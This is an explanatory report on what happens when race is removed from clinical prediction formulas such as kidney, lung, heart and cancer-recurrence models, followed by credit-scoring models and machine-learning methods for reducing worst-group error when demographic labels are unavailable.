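Doctors judge kidney function by filtration rate, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Measuring the rate directly requires injecting a tracer, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Earlier studies had found more creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured rate. The 2009 formula therefore raised a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. An older formula raised it by 21.2%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

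The 2021 formula uses only creatinine, age and sex. For a 50-year-old man with 1.5 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, the two formulas give:

2009: 141 × (1.5/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^50 = 53, or 53 × 1.159 = 62 if he is Black

2021: 142 × (1.5/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 = 56

A rate below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease. If this man is Black, the new formula lowers his estimated rate to below 60. If he is not, it raises his estimated rate slightly, but the rate stays below 60.

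*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the formulas on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 studies that had measured the rate directly. It also tested cystatin C, a blood protein used for the same purpose as creatinine. In the table, a positive error means the formula overestimates kidney function.

| Formula | Median error: Black, others | Estimates within 30% of the measured rate: Black, others |
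|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7, +0.5 | 85.1%, 89.5% |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | −7.1, +0.5 | 86.4%, 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6, +3.9 | 87.2%, 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, without race | +0.1, −0.7 | 84.6%, 88.9% |
| Both, with race | +2.5, +0.6 | 88.6%, 92.4% |
| Both, refitted without race | −0.1, +2.9 | 90.5%, 90.8% |

Some hospitals had deleted the race term, which nearly doubled the size of the median error for Black patients. Refitting the formula left that error about as large as it had been with the race term but reversed its direction, and it gave everyone else an error of similar size. The difference between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6. However, the gap in the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate almost closed, because that share rose by 2 percentage points for Black participants and fell by 3 for the others.

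A formula that uses only creatinine and ignores race can move the median error from one group to the other but cannot remove it. When the researchers varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, each group's error changed, but the difference between the two errors stayed the same. The old formula's overestimate for Black patients is less certain. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured filtration rate, the overestimate disappeared, and the formula underestimated the rate for everyone else instead.

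### Who gained and lost from the kidney formula

Inker and colleagues projected that the refitted creatinine formula would raise the share of Black adults counted as having chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, about 0.6 million more people. Among other adults the share would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, about 3.2 million fewer. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* found a similar shift in survey data from 2017–2018. The share with a low filtration rate rose from 6.8% to 9.7% among Black adults and fell from 8.5% to 6.4% among white adults. *When equations disagree* reported that up to 29% of patients in its cohort no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new formula, and that this could delay their diagnosis.

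A lower estimate of kidney function can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also rule out a drug or reduce its dose. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation of 340 Black patients from early trials of cancer drugs. Without the race term, the number who would have been ineligible or needed a different dose rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Deleting the term from the 2009 formula, as the simulation did, produces larger underestimates than the 2021 formula. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* applied the 2021 formula to 300 Black patients taking diabetes drugs and found little effect on doses or eligibility.

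The clearest gain for Black patients came from a separate policy on transplants. The old formula had delayed when they could start building up waiting time for a kidney. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the lost time. HealthDay's *wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports on a study of 181,314 candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. In the study, 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Among other candidates the change was 0.6 per 1,000, too small to distinguish from zero. Rates then fell slowly in both groups, at the same pace.

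The study compared trends before and after the policy, so some other change at the same time might explain the result, but a general increase in transplants would have shown up among other candidates too. Figures from UNOS (2024), which runs the network, are consistent with the study. Over two years, the share of kidney transplants that went to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points, and a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of listing rose by 3.2 points.

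The kidney function formula no longer used race, but hospitals still needed to know candidates' race to restore lost waiting time. They also needed old laboratory results. At the transplant centre in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible Black patients gained waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary records. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that some centres have applied the policy more consistently than others.

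### How far cystatin C replaced race

The race term had compensated for a weakness of creatinine, which depends on muscle mass and diet as well as on the kidneys. Cystatin C depends less on muscle mass and diet. The formula that combines the two markers without race has almost no median error for Black patients, and about 91% of its estimates are within 30% of the measured rate, both for Black patients and for others. That share is higher for both groups than it was under the old creatinine formula with race. However, the new formula overestimates kidney function by 2.9 in patients who are not Black.

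*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found that formulas using cystatin C alone had an average error of 0.5 or less in both groups. The pool includes the data of Inker and colleagues, so this finding is only partly independent support. *Prediction of cardiovascular events and all-cause mortality* followed African American adults and found that estimates that included cystatin C were more strongly related to later heart disease and death than estimates from creatinine alone.

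A hospital that switches to cystatin C could lose more accuracy from a badly calibrated test than it gains from the switch. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, studied 1,167 people with moderate kidney disease in England. Adding cystatin C to the 2021 formula raised the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate from 88.0% to 94.9%. But the laboratory's cystatin C readings were too high at first, and correcting them raised the share for the formula that uses only cystatin C from 72.5% to 89.5%. Only 60 of the participants were Black, too few to settle how well the formulas work for Black patients in England.

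The cystatin C test also cost about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine, and *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* notes that it is still not routine. Cystatin C can replace nearly everything that race contributed to the estimate, but patients whose doctors order only creatinine get the less accurate race-free estimate.

### Lung function

A breathing test measures how much air a patient can blow out, often in one second, and compares the result with a normal value for people of the same age, height and sex. Laboratories used to apply different normal values for different races. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single standard for all races. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that this standard is a weighted average of the race-specific values, so it adds no new information about the patient.

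Suppose the old standards put the normal volume at 4.0 litres for a white patient and 3.4 for a Black patient, and the new standard puts it at 3.7 for both. If a doctor treats anything below 80% of normal as abnormal, a Black patient who blows 2.8 litres goes from a normal result (82%) to an abnormal one (76%), and a white patient who blows 3.1 litres goes from an abnormal result (78%) to a normal one (84%).

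*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reanalysed tests from a safety-net hospital and found that fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients had normal results under the new standard. The shift does not show which standard is right, because the tests measure lung volume accurately under both, and the dispute is over what counts as healthy.

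*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* used later test results to compare the two standards. Black patients whom the race-neutral standard moved from normal to abnormal went on to have lung function much like that of Black patients who were abnormal under both standards. White patients who moved from abnormal to normal resembled white patients who were normal under both. The results favour the race-neutral standard, but they come from one medical centre and compare patients only with others of the same race.

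Reclassification can help or harm the same person. An abnormal result may bring specialist care, but it can also affect whether a patient qualifies for surgery, a job or insurance.

### Heart disease

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations replaced older American equations for the risk of heart attack and stroke, and dropped race as an input. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, the developers also used newer records of 3.2 million adults, 13% of them Black, and added measures of kidney health and an optional index of social deprivation.

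*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the race-free PREVENT equations with the older race-based ones on 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. Both sets of equations ranked patients by risk about equally well. The older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's predictions were much closer to actual outcomes. A race-free model can therefore estimate risk more accurately than a race-based one for every group. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because PREVENT also used newer data, which alone could have corrected a general overestimate.

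Later results vary more across groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups reports calibration on a scale where 1 means that predicted and observed risks agree on average. Calibration was 0.84 for 424,277 white patients and 1.18 for 110,855 Asian patients, so the equations erred in opposite directions for the two groups. Among Asian patients, it ranged from 1.04 for patients of Southeast Asian origin to 1.39 for those of Korean origin. Adding "Asian" as an input would correct the average for Asian patients but leave most of the differences among these subgroups.

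PREVENT may also harm people with HIV, a group not defined by race. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* found that it predicts lower risks for them than the older equations do, and that many fewer of them would be recommended statins. Earlier research suggests that the older equations already underestimated their risk. The study had no records of later heart attacks or strokes, so it could not check this directly.

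### Cancer recurrence

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compares models fitted with and without race to the same records, which isolates the effect of race more cleanly. The records covered 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The cancer came back within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.5% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients.

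They tested each model on patients it had not been fitted to, and counted a predicted risk of 5% or more as a warning. The table gives the share of recurrences the models missed and the share of patients without a recurrence who got a false alarm.

| Patients | Recurrences missed: without race, with race | False alarms: without race, with race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1%, 7.9% | 69.1%, 64.1% |
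| Black | 8.3%, 7.0% | 65.0%, 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0%, 9.2% | 70.0%, 75.7% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0%, 1.6% | 64.4%, 81.9% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out can make predictions worse for minority patients. Their strongest evidence is that the model without race was miscalibrated for Black patients. Its predicted risks were too high at the low end and too low at the high end, and including race largely fixed this.

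The evidence on missed recurrences is weaker. Multiplying the table's percentages by each group's recurrence rate suggests that the model with race would catch roughly one more recurrence among Black patients, three more among Hispanic patients and five more among Asian patients, but would miss about ten more among white patients. It would also give about 170 more false alarms to minority patients and 100 fewer to white patients. Net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against false alarms, was higher without race for Black patients (72.5%, against 70.9% with race) and white patients, and lower for Hispanic and Asian patients. Including race mainly moved errors between groups, and whether a group gained depends on how much worse a missed recurrence is than an unnecessary test.

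Separate models for each group ranked patients by risk less accurately in every group than the model without race did, and the losses were larger for minority patients. Khor and colleagues put this down to the small number of patients in each group, which agrees with what Rolf and colleagues found about group attributes and scarce records.

Other cancer models vary in how much they depend on race. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* found that removing race made predicted risks too high for some groups and too low for others. Without race, the model flagged a smaller share of the Black and Hispanic women who went on to develop advanced cancer, and a larger share of the Asian and white women who did. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, race added nothing significant once the model had the other variables,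 so a developer could drop it with little loss of accuracy.

### When family history is less reliable

Including race can also improve a prediction when another input is less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using survey and cancer records of 53,805 Black and 24,031 white adults, mostly from community health centres in the American South.

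Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants. A race-blind model has to use one figure for everybody, in this case 26%. It therefore gave too little weight to family history for white participants, and treated the lack of a reported history as the same sign of lower risk for everyone.

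The researchers then let the model use race, both directly and to adjust the weight of family history. This barely improved its ability to rank Black participants by risk, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and hardly changed its ability to rank white participants. It had a larger effect on who counted as high-risk. The race-blind model had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race raised the Black share of the riskier half from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black participants would qualify if a programme screened that half.

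Under-reporting is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose 10% of a group have a family history that doubles their risk from 1% to 2%, and half of them do not report it. The risk among people who report no history rises only to 1.05%, so a reported history would still almost double the risk. For the link to disappear, many reported histories would also have to be wrong, or the groups would have to differ in some other way. Zink and colleagues found the same pattern when they coded the answers differently and when they controlled for income, education and insurance, but they had no independent record of the participants' relatives.

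### The dispute over race in medical formulas

Critics of using race in medical formulas argue that it is a poor proxy for the actual causes of the differences. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces the race term in the kidney formula to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, and says the term has led to late diagnoses and delayed transplants. A single multiplier also makes the same adjustment for everyone in a racial category. In the safety-net lung study, Black patients included immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as Black Americans, and technicians sometimes inferred a patient's race instead of asking.

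A race term may also reduce the incentive to find a better predictor. Formulas that used cystatin C existed by 2012, and the one that used it alone needed no race term, but few laboratories had adopted the test by 2021. Cost explains some of the delay, but a correction that makes the average error small for each group also gives a hospital less reason to pay for a test that would be more accurate for individuals.

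Those who would keep race in some formulas reply that the difference it represented remains after race is removed. If Black patients fall ill more often than other patients with the same recorded facts, a race-blind model will underestimate their risk, whatever the reason. Khor and colleagues attribute the higher recurrence rates to structural racism and call the use of race a practical, short-term measure. Zink and colleagues also present it as a way to cope with today's records, but warn that using race can do harm when a model learns from biased outcomes.

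The two sides disagree more on principle than on the evidence. Both would prefer to replace race with a variable that measures the underlying cause, and Khor and colleagues cite cases where researchers did this without losing accuracy for any group. The two sides disagree about what to do until such a variable is found. The breast-cancer study supports keeping race if removing it would leave women at high risk without extra screening. The lung study supports removing it, because the race-specific standard appears to have labelled impaired lungs as normal. In both cases, the best evidence is what later happened to the patients whose classification changed.

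### Credit models with and without race

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage records to compare traditional default models with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer models. The paper attributed most of this disparity to the newer models' greater flexibility, and less to their ability to infer race from other variables. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) simulated loan pricing from mortgage data and found that excluding race does not prevent disparities, and that including it can reduce them.

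Regulators have often focused on whether a model's inputs are proxies for race. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) recounts that the Federal Reserve examined credit scores in 2007 and accepted that they affect groups differently, but found no disparate impact because the underlying credit characteristics were not proxies for race under its definition. Lenders also say that scoring extends more credit to minority applicants than the methods it replaced. Both claims could be true even if a score predicts repayment less accurately for one group, so neither shows whether a better model exists.

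### Searching for less discriminatory models

A lender can look for a better model without using race as an input, because many models may be equally accurate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two such models can make opposite predictions about the same person and can differ in how often they approve each group.

The hypothetical lender's model approves 72.5% of group A and 55% of group B, and makes 150 mistakes on 1,000 applicants. Suppose a second model makes the same decisions, except that it approves 20 more people in group B who would repay and 20 fewer people in group A who would repay. It also makes 150 mistakes, but it approves 70% of group A and 65% of group B. The approval gap shrinks from 17.5 points to 5, and both groups now have an error rate of 15%.

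Overall accuracy did not change, but group A's error rose from 12.5% to 15%, and 20 creditworthy applicants lost their loans. A challenger in court could present the second model as a less discriminatory alternative, but it would not be an improvement on the fairness-accuracy frontier, because such an improvement requires that neither group's error rise.

*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how practitioners searched for less discriminatory models. They started with a model built without regard to protected groups, measured its disparities, and then changed its variables and settings, looking for one that predicted about as well with smaller disparities. With a traditional model, they could only add or drop variables, for example by replacing one credit score with another. Machine learning gave them more settings to adjust. In their own work, the practitioners found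 a less discriminatory model in many cases but not all.

The law has never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up for fairness. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) finds that some courts in employment cases required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal employment agency suggested "comparably effective". A model that makes two more mistakes per 1,000 applicants but cuts the approval gap by 10 points could meet the second standard but not the first. *Algorithmic UDAP* proposes accepting a loss of accuracy if the gain in fairness outweighs it, but someone still has to decide how much each is worth.

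Lenders may also be able to add a better measurement, as medicine did with cystatin C. People with short credit histories resemble Zink and colleagues' participants with missing family histories, because the lack of a record reveals little about them. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) argues that data from outside the credit file could help such borrowers show they are creditworthy, which might both improve accuracy and narrow the gap. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that from the kidney studies, which checked each formula against a direct measurement in both groups.

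## Reducing error for the worst-off group when nobody's group is known

The kidney and cancer studies could compare errors by race because researchers or hospitals had recorded it. A card issuer that has never recorded race cannot compute its model's error for any racial group. It can still try to protect the group its model serves worst by keeping errors low for every sizeable set of applicants. Several methods for this adapt a procedure that works when the groups are known.

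### Minimax training with known groups

Minimax training looks for the model with the smallest worst-group error. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find it by repeatedly changing how much each group counts:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the records.
2. Train the model that minimises the weighted sum of the group errors.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its error), where η sets the size of the step.
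4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many rounds. The finished system picks one of the rounds' models at random.

In the earlier example, an outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a variable in Red and by 3 in Blue. Suppose Red makes up 80% of the records, noise adds 1 to each group's squared error, and η = 0.5.

| Round | Red's share of the weight | Shared slope | Red error | Blue error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
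| 1 | 80% | 1.40 | 1.16 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.91 | 1.82 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Any other slope would raise one group's error above 2, so the third model has the lowest possible worst-group error. Its average error over all records is 2, up from 1.64.

If errors lie between 0 and 1 and there are K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds bring the worst-group error within ε of its minimum. For ε = 0.05, that is about 140 rounds with two groups and about 920 with a hundred. The proof assumes that every round finds the model with the lowest weighted error. This is possible for linear models with squared error, but for yes-or-no classifiers, training can usually only approximate the best model.

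A second version of the algorithm minimises the average error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. In the example, raising the cap from 2 to 2.5 lowers the average error from 2 to 1.78. A developer who wants to control false-positive rates needs the cap, because a model that rejects everyone has no false positives.

The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input, and the groups can overlap, so a developer can protect women, Black applicants and Black women at once. But the method relies on measuring each group's error, and these measurements are least reliable for the smallest group.

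### Protecting every group above a minimum size

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues wanted similar protection in services such as speech recognition, whose developers often don't know their users' backgrounds. Users who get poor results may leave, so the developer has fewer records of people like them, and the next model is less accurate for that group. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary retraining, the developer had almost no records from one of them.

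Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst reweighting of the records within a set limit. With n records, let ℓᵢ be the loss on record i and qᵢ its weight, where the weights add up to one. DRO chooses the model that minimises:

the largest value of Σ qᵢℓᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σ (nqᵢ − 1)² ≤ (1/α − 1)²

Here α is the smallest share of the population that a group may have. The limit allows all the weight to fall on any one group of at least that size, so no such group's average loss can exceed the DRO loss, whoever its members are.

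In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) compare DRO with a simpler measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the share α of records with the largest losses. They prove that the worst group's loss is at most the CVaR, which is at most the DRO loss. The table shows this for five records and α = 40%, so every group has at least two members.

| Record | Hidden group | Loss | Ordinary weight | CVaR weight | DRO weight |
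|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.6 | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| 5 | B | 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 77% |
| Weighted loss | | | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Group B's true average loss is 0.6, which is below both limits. If retraining brings the DRO loss down to 0.5, the developer knows that neither group's average loss is above 0.5, without knowing who is in group B.

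The limit can be far above any real group's error. The hypothetical lender's model makes 150 mistakes on 1,000 applicants, and group B has 200 members. The worst possible set of 200 people includes all 150 mistakes, so the lender can be sure only that group B's error is at most 75%, although it is actually 25%. If the lender only counts mistakes, it also has no reason to change its training, because it can lower the 75% only by making fewer mistakes overall. DRO and CVaR therefore use graded losses, such as −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

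### High losses from bad luck and wrong labels

Graded losses create a different problem. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants with identical files repay and 30 default. An ordinary model gives each of them a 70% chance of repaying, so the loss is 0.36 for a repayer and 1.20 for a defaulter. With α = 30%, CVaR counts only the defaulters' losses. It is lowest when the model gives everyone a 50% chance, which reduces the largest losses to 0.69 but makes the prediction useless. The 30 defaulters had high losses because theirs was the less likely outcome for applicants with that file, not because they were a badly served group.

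Wrong labels have a similar effect. If a model gives the true outcome a 95% chance, the loss is 0.05 when the record is right and 3.0 when it is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 records are wrong like this, they could make up the entire highest-loss 5%, and the model would train on those errors. In tests by Li and colleagues, a variant of DRO that discards the highest losses as probable outliers did much better than DRO.

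They also compared four methods that know only α with a minimax method that uses group labels. The groups were the four combinations of sex and race. The table gives overall accuracy, then accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | Census income | Law students | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 76.3%, 69.7% | 79.9%, 56.1% | 54.9%, 47.7% |
| CVaR | 75.1%, 69.9% | 75.0%, 57.1% | 53.4%, 48.8% |
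| Blind Pareto Fairness | 82.1%, 76.9% | 87.0%, 75.9% | 59.9%, 56.4% |
| Intrinsic ReWeighting | 84.4%, 79.8% | 87.2%, 77.4% | 66.3%, 64.6% |
| Minimax, with group labels | 85.3%, 81.2% | 88.3%, 78.7% | 66.4%, 63.9% |

DRO did poorly on the census data. About 70% of the men there had low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be nearly as accurate for men as DRO was for its worst group. The smallest group made up less than 5% of the records, and an α that low lets DRO concentrate on very few people.

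Blind Pareto Fairness avoids this by keeping a minimum weight on every record. Intrinsic ReWeighting, the researchers' own method, bases each record's weight on whether training on it would reduce the largest losses in general, judged by the same kind of gradient comparison as in Fair Influential Sampling. A high-loss record gets no weight if learning from it would not help the others. It came within 1.4 percentage points of the labelled method's worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. The comparison does not include ordinary training, so it does not show how much any of the methods helped the worst group.

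### Adversarial reweighting

DRO can give a large weight to a single odd record. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, make this harder by having a second model choose the weights. Their method, ARL, solves:

minimise over the predictor, maximise over the second model: Σ wᵢℓᵢ

The second model calculates each weight wᵢ from the contents of the record. In alternating steps, it adjusts the weights to raise the total, and the predictor learns to lower it. If the predictor errs on 30% of young renters and 10% of everyone else, the second model can learn to give young renters more weight. Because the second model is linear, it cannot easily single out a few mislabelled people scattered through the data. ARL also does not need a value for α.

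This protection fails if the wrong labels, such as people who repaid but were recorded as defaulting, are concentrated in a group that can be identified from postcodes. The second model may then find high loss there and make the predictor fit the false defaults more closely.

ARL aims to improve AUC for the worst-off group, while later comparisons have mostly measured other things. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, report these results, with sex as the sensitive attribute in the census data and race in the reoffending data:

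| Data and training | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, ordinary | 85.6% | 4.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Census, ARL | 86.1% | 3.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Reoffending, ordinary | 68.1% | 24.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Reoffending, ARL | 67.2% | 19.7 points | 28.6 points |

ARL narrowed the equalized-odds gap somewhat but widened the demographic-parity gap by 5 points in one dataset and more than 11 in the other. Making predictions more accurate for a group can move its approval rate in either direction, so this result does not refute the method, but a lender should not use ARL to pursue demographic parity. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about worst-case training in general, although it cites some studies in which such training improved equalized odds.

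The survey also describes Sure, a successor to ARL that addresses the criticism that regions of high error shift during training. Sure divides the model's internal representations into bins, finds the bin with the most errors and merges it with its neighbours. It raises the weight of that region only if the excess error is statistically significant, and otherwise continues with ordinary training. This reduces the risk of giving extra weight to errors that are due to chance, but the region it finds may be unrelated to race or sex.

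### Reckoner

*Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different observation: a simple model that predicted reoffending had larger racial disparities where it was more confident. Differences between racial groups in true-positive and false-positive rates were at most 13 percentage points where the model's confidence was below 60%, but 35 to 37 points where it was above 80%. The researchers suspect that models learn biased labels as rules and then apply them with high confidence.

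Their method, Reckoner, tries to make confident predictions behave more like uncertain ones:

1. Train a simple model and divide the records at 60% confidence.
2. Start one neural network on the high-confidence records and another on the low-confidence records.
3. Add noise to the inputs, and learn during training how much to add.
4. Train the low-confidence network briefly on the other network's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes.
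5. Mix some of its parameters into the high-confidence network, then train that network on the recorded outcomes.
6. Reset the low-confidence network and repeat from step 4. The high-confidence network makes the final predictions.

The table gives accuracy, the equalized-odds gap and the parity gap, with race as the sensitive attribute. New Adult is a newer set of census income records.

| Method | Reoffending | New Adult |
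|---|---|---|
| DRO | 64.9%, 23.1, 25.3 | 85.2%, 11.6, 12.2 |
| ARL | 65.3%, 23.0, 25.4 | 85.4%, 11.8, 13.1 |
| Reckoner | 64.9%, 17.5, 20.7 | 85.4%, 5.8, 9.8 |
| Reckoner without the second network | 64.4%, 18.0, 21.2 | 85.5%, 4.8, 9.1 |

Reckoner had narrower gaps than DRO and ARL at almost the same accuracy, but the last row casts doubt on the explanation. Removing the second network narrowed both gaps on New Adult, and the differences on the reoffending data are within the variation between runs. That leaves an ordinary neural network with learned noise in its inputs. Removing only the noise barely changed the gaps, so the noise does not explain the result either. Ni and colleagues did not include an ordinary network in the comparison, so some of Reckoner's advantage may come from the type of network.

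DRO's accuracy on the reoffending data was 10 points higher here than in the tests by Li and colleagues. The two teams prepared the data differently and may also have chosen different settings for DRO. A single comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well DRO would work for a particular lender.

### Learning a partition of the population

Another approach is to let the data decide who needs a separate model. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a neural network to divide people into parts, and at the same time train a simple linear model for each part. They aim for two properties:

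- Rationality: each part's own model makes no more errors on that part than one model trained on everybody would.
- Envy-freeness: each part's own model makes no more errors on that part than any other part's model would.

Training maximises the average advantage that each part's own model has over these alternatives. A penalty keeps the parts similar in size, because otherwise the network tends to put nearly everyone in one part. The table compares the accuracy of a single linear model, separate models for two groups defined by a recorded attribute, and separate models for two learned parts.

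| Data and recorded attribute | One model | Split by attribute | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| German credit risk, sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

As Chen and colleagues' tests of separate models would suggest, splitting by sex did badly on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records. The learned parts did better in all three datasets. Some of this gain comes from using two linear models instead of one, since ordinary clustering into two parts also reached 82.9% on the census data and 73.2% on the credit data.

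The guarantee applies to the learned parts, not to groups defined by race or sex. Suppose each of two parts contains 400 members of group A and 100 of group B. In each part, one shared model makes 60 errors on A and 20 on B, while the part's own model makes 40 on A and 30 on B. Each part has a lower error rate with its own model (14%) than with the shared one (16%), but group B's error rate rises from 20% to 30%.

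In the reoffending data, non-white men under 45 were overrepresented in one learned part, and non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other. So the parts were related to protected groups but did not match them. Cai and colleagues also prove that learned parts can do at least as well as a split by the sensitive attribute, but the proof assumes the permitted variables reveal that attribute.

### Estimating hidden groups with mixture models

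Lin and Booth try to recover the missing groups themselves. They assume that some variables have a different distribution in each group, and look for hidden classes that would explain the mixture:

1. Choose variables that probably depend on the missing attribute.
2. Find the class sizes and distributions that fit these variables best.
3. Calculate each person's probability of belonging to each class.
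4. Remove from every variable the part that these probabilities predict.
5. Train the model with a penalty on predictions that vary with the class probabilities.

If class k has share p_k and its members have the variables x with probability f_k(x), then:

P(class k | x) = p_k f_k(x) / Σ p_j f_j(x)

Suppose half of all applicants are in class 1, where 60% rent their homes, and half are in class 2, where 20% do. A renter has a 0.3/0.4 = 75% chance of being in class 1. But the lender sees only that 40% of applicants rent. It would see the same figure if 80% of applicants were in class 1, half of them rented, and no one in class 2 did. The lender therefore cannot identify two classes from one yes-or-no variable. It needs at least three such variables, and even three may not be enough.

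The classes must also differ sharply. If two classes make up 80% and 20% of the population and the lender has one bell-shaped numerical variable, Lin and Booth's condition guarantees 95% accuracy when the class averages are about 4 standard deviations apart. Few variables in a credit file are likely to separate racial groups that well.

The estimated classes matched the real groups only loosely. The AUC was 0.70 for sex in the census data, 0.62 for race in the reoffending data and 0.57 for sex in a set of heart recordings, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The census result is weak given that the chosen variables included relationship status, which has the categories "husband" and "wife." Oneto and colleagues, who trained on recorded sex, predicted it correctly for about 88% of people in the census data. Without labels, a mixture model finds whatever division best explains the variables,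 which might be between old and young people instead of men and women.

Even so, the method narrowed the equalized-odds gap on the census data from 4.6 points to 2.5, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.7%. On the reoffending data, the gap fell from 24.2 points to 13.0 with almost no loss of accuracy. A model constrained with people's recorded race had a gap of 15.4 points, so the mixture method's advantage cannot have come from accurate knowledge of the groups. Its parity results are harder to judge because Lin and Booth measured them with the estimated classes.

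Step 4 can also remove useful information. Suppose half the variation in a predictor lies between the classes and half within them, and the predictor explains two thirds of the variation in the outcome. After step 4, it explains only one third.

### Choosing settings without labels

The studies that reported results for race or sex needed recorded groups to evaluate their models, and some also used them at earlier stages. Li and colleagues calculated α from the recorded groups. Ni and colleagues needed race to discover that gaps grew with confidence. For the census data, Lin and Booth used variables that earlier research had identified as related to sex.

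A lender without labels can estimate α more easily than the rest. Li and colleagues suggest randomised response, a survey method that hides individual answers. Each applicant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "group B" for heads and "group A" for tails. If β is the share who say "group B," then:

α = 2β − ½

If 35% of 1,000 applicants say "group B," the estimated share is 20%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The lender can estimate the group's size but cannot be sure who belongs to it.

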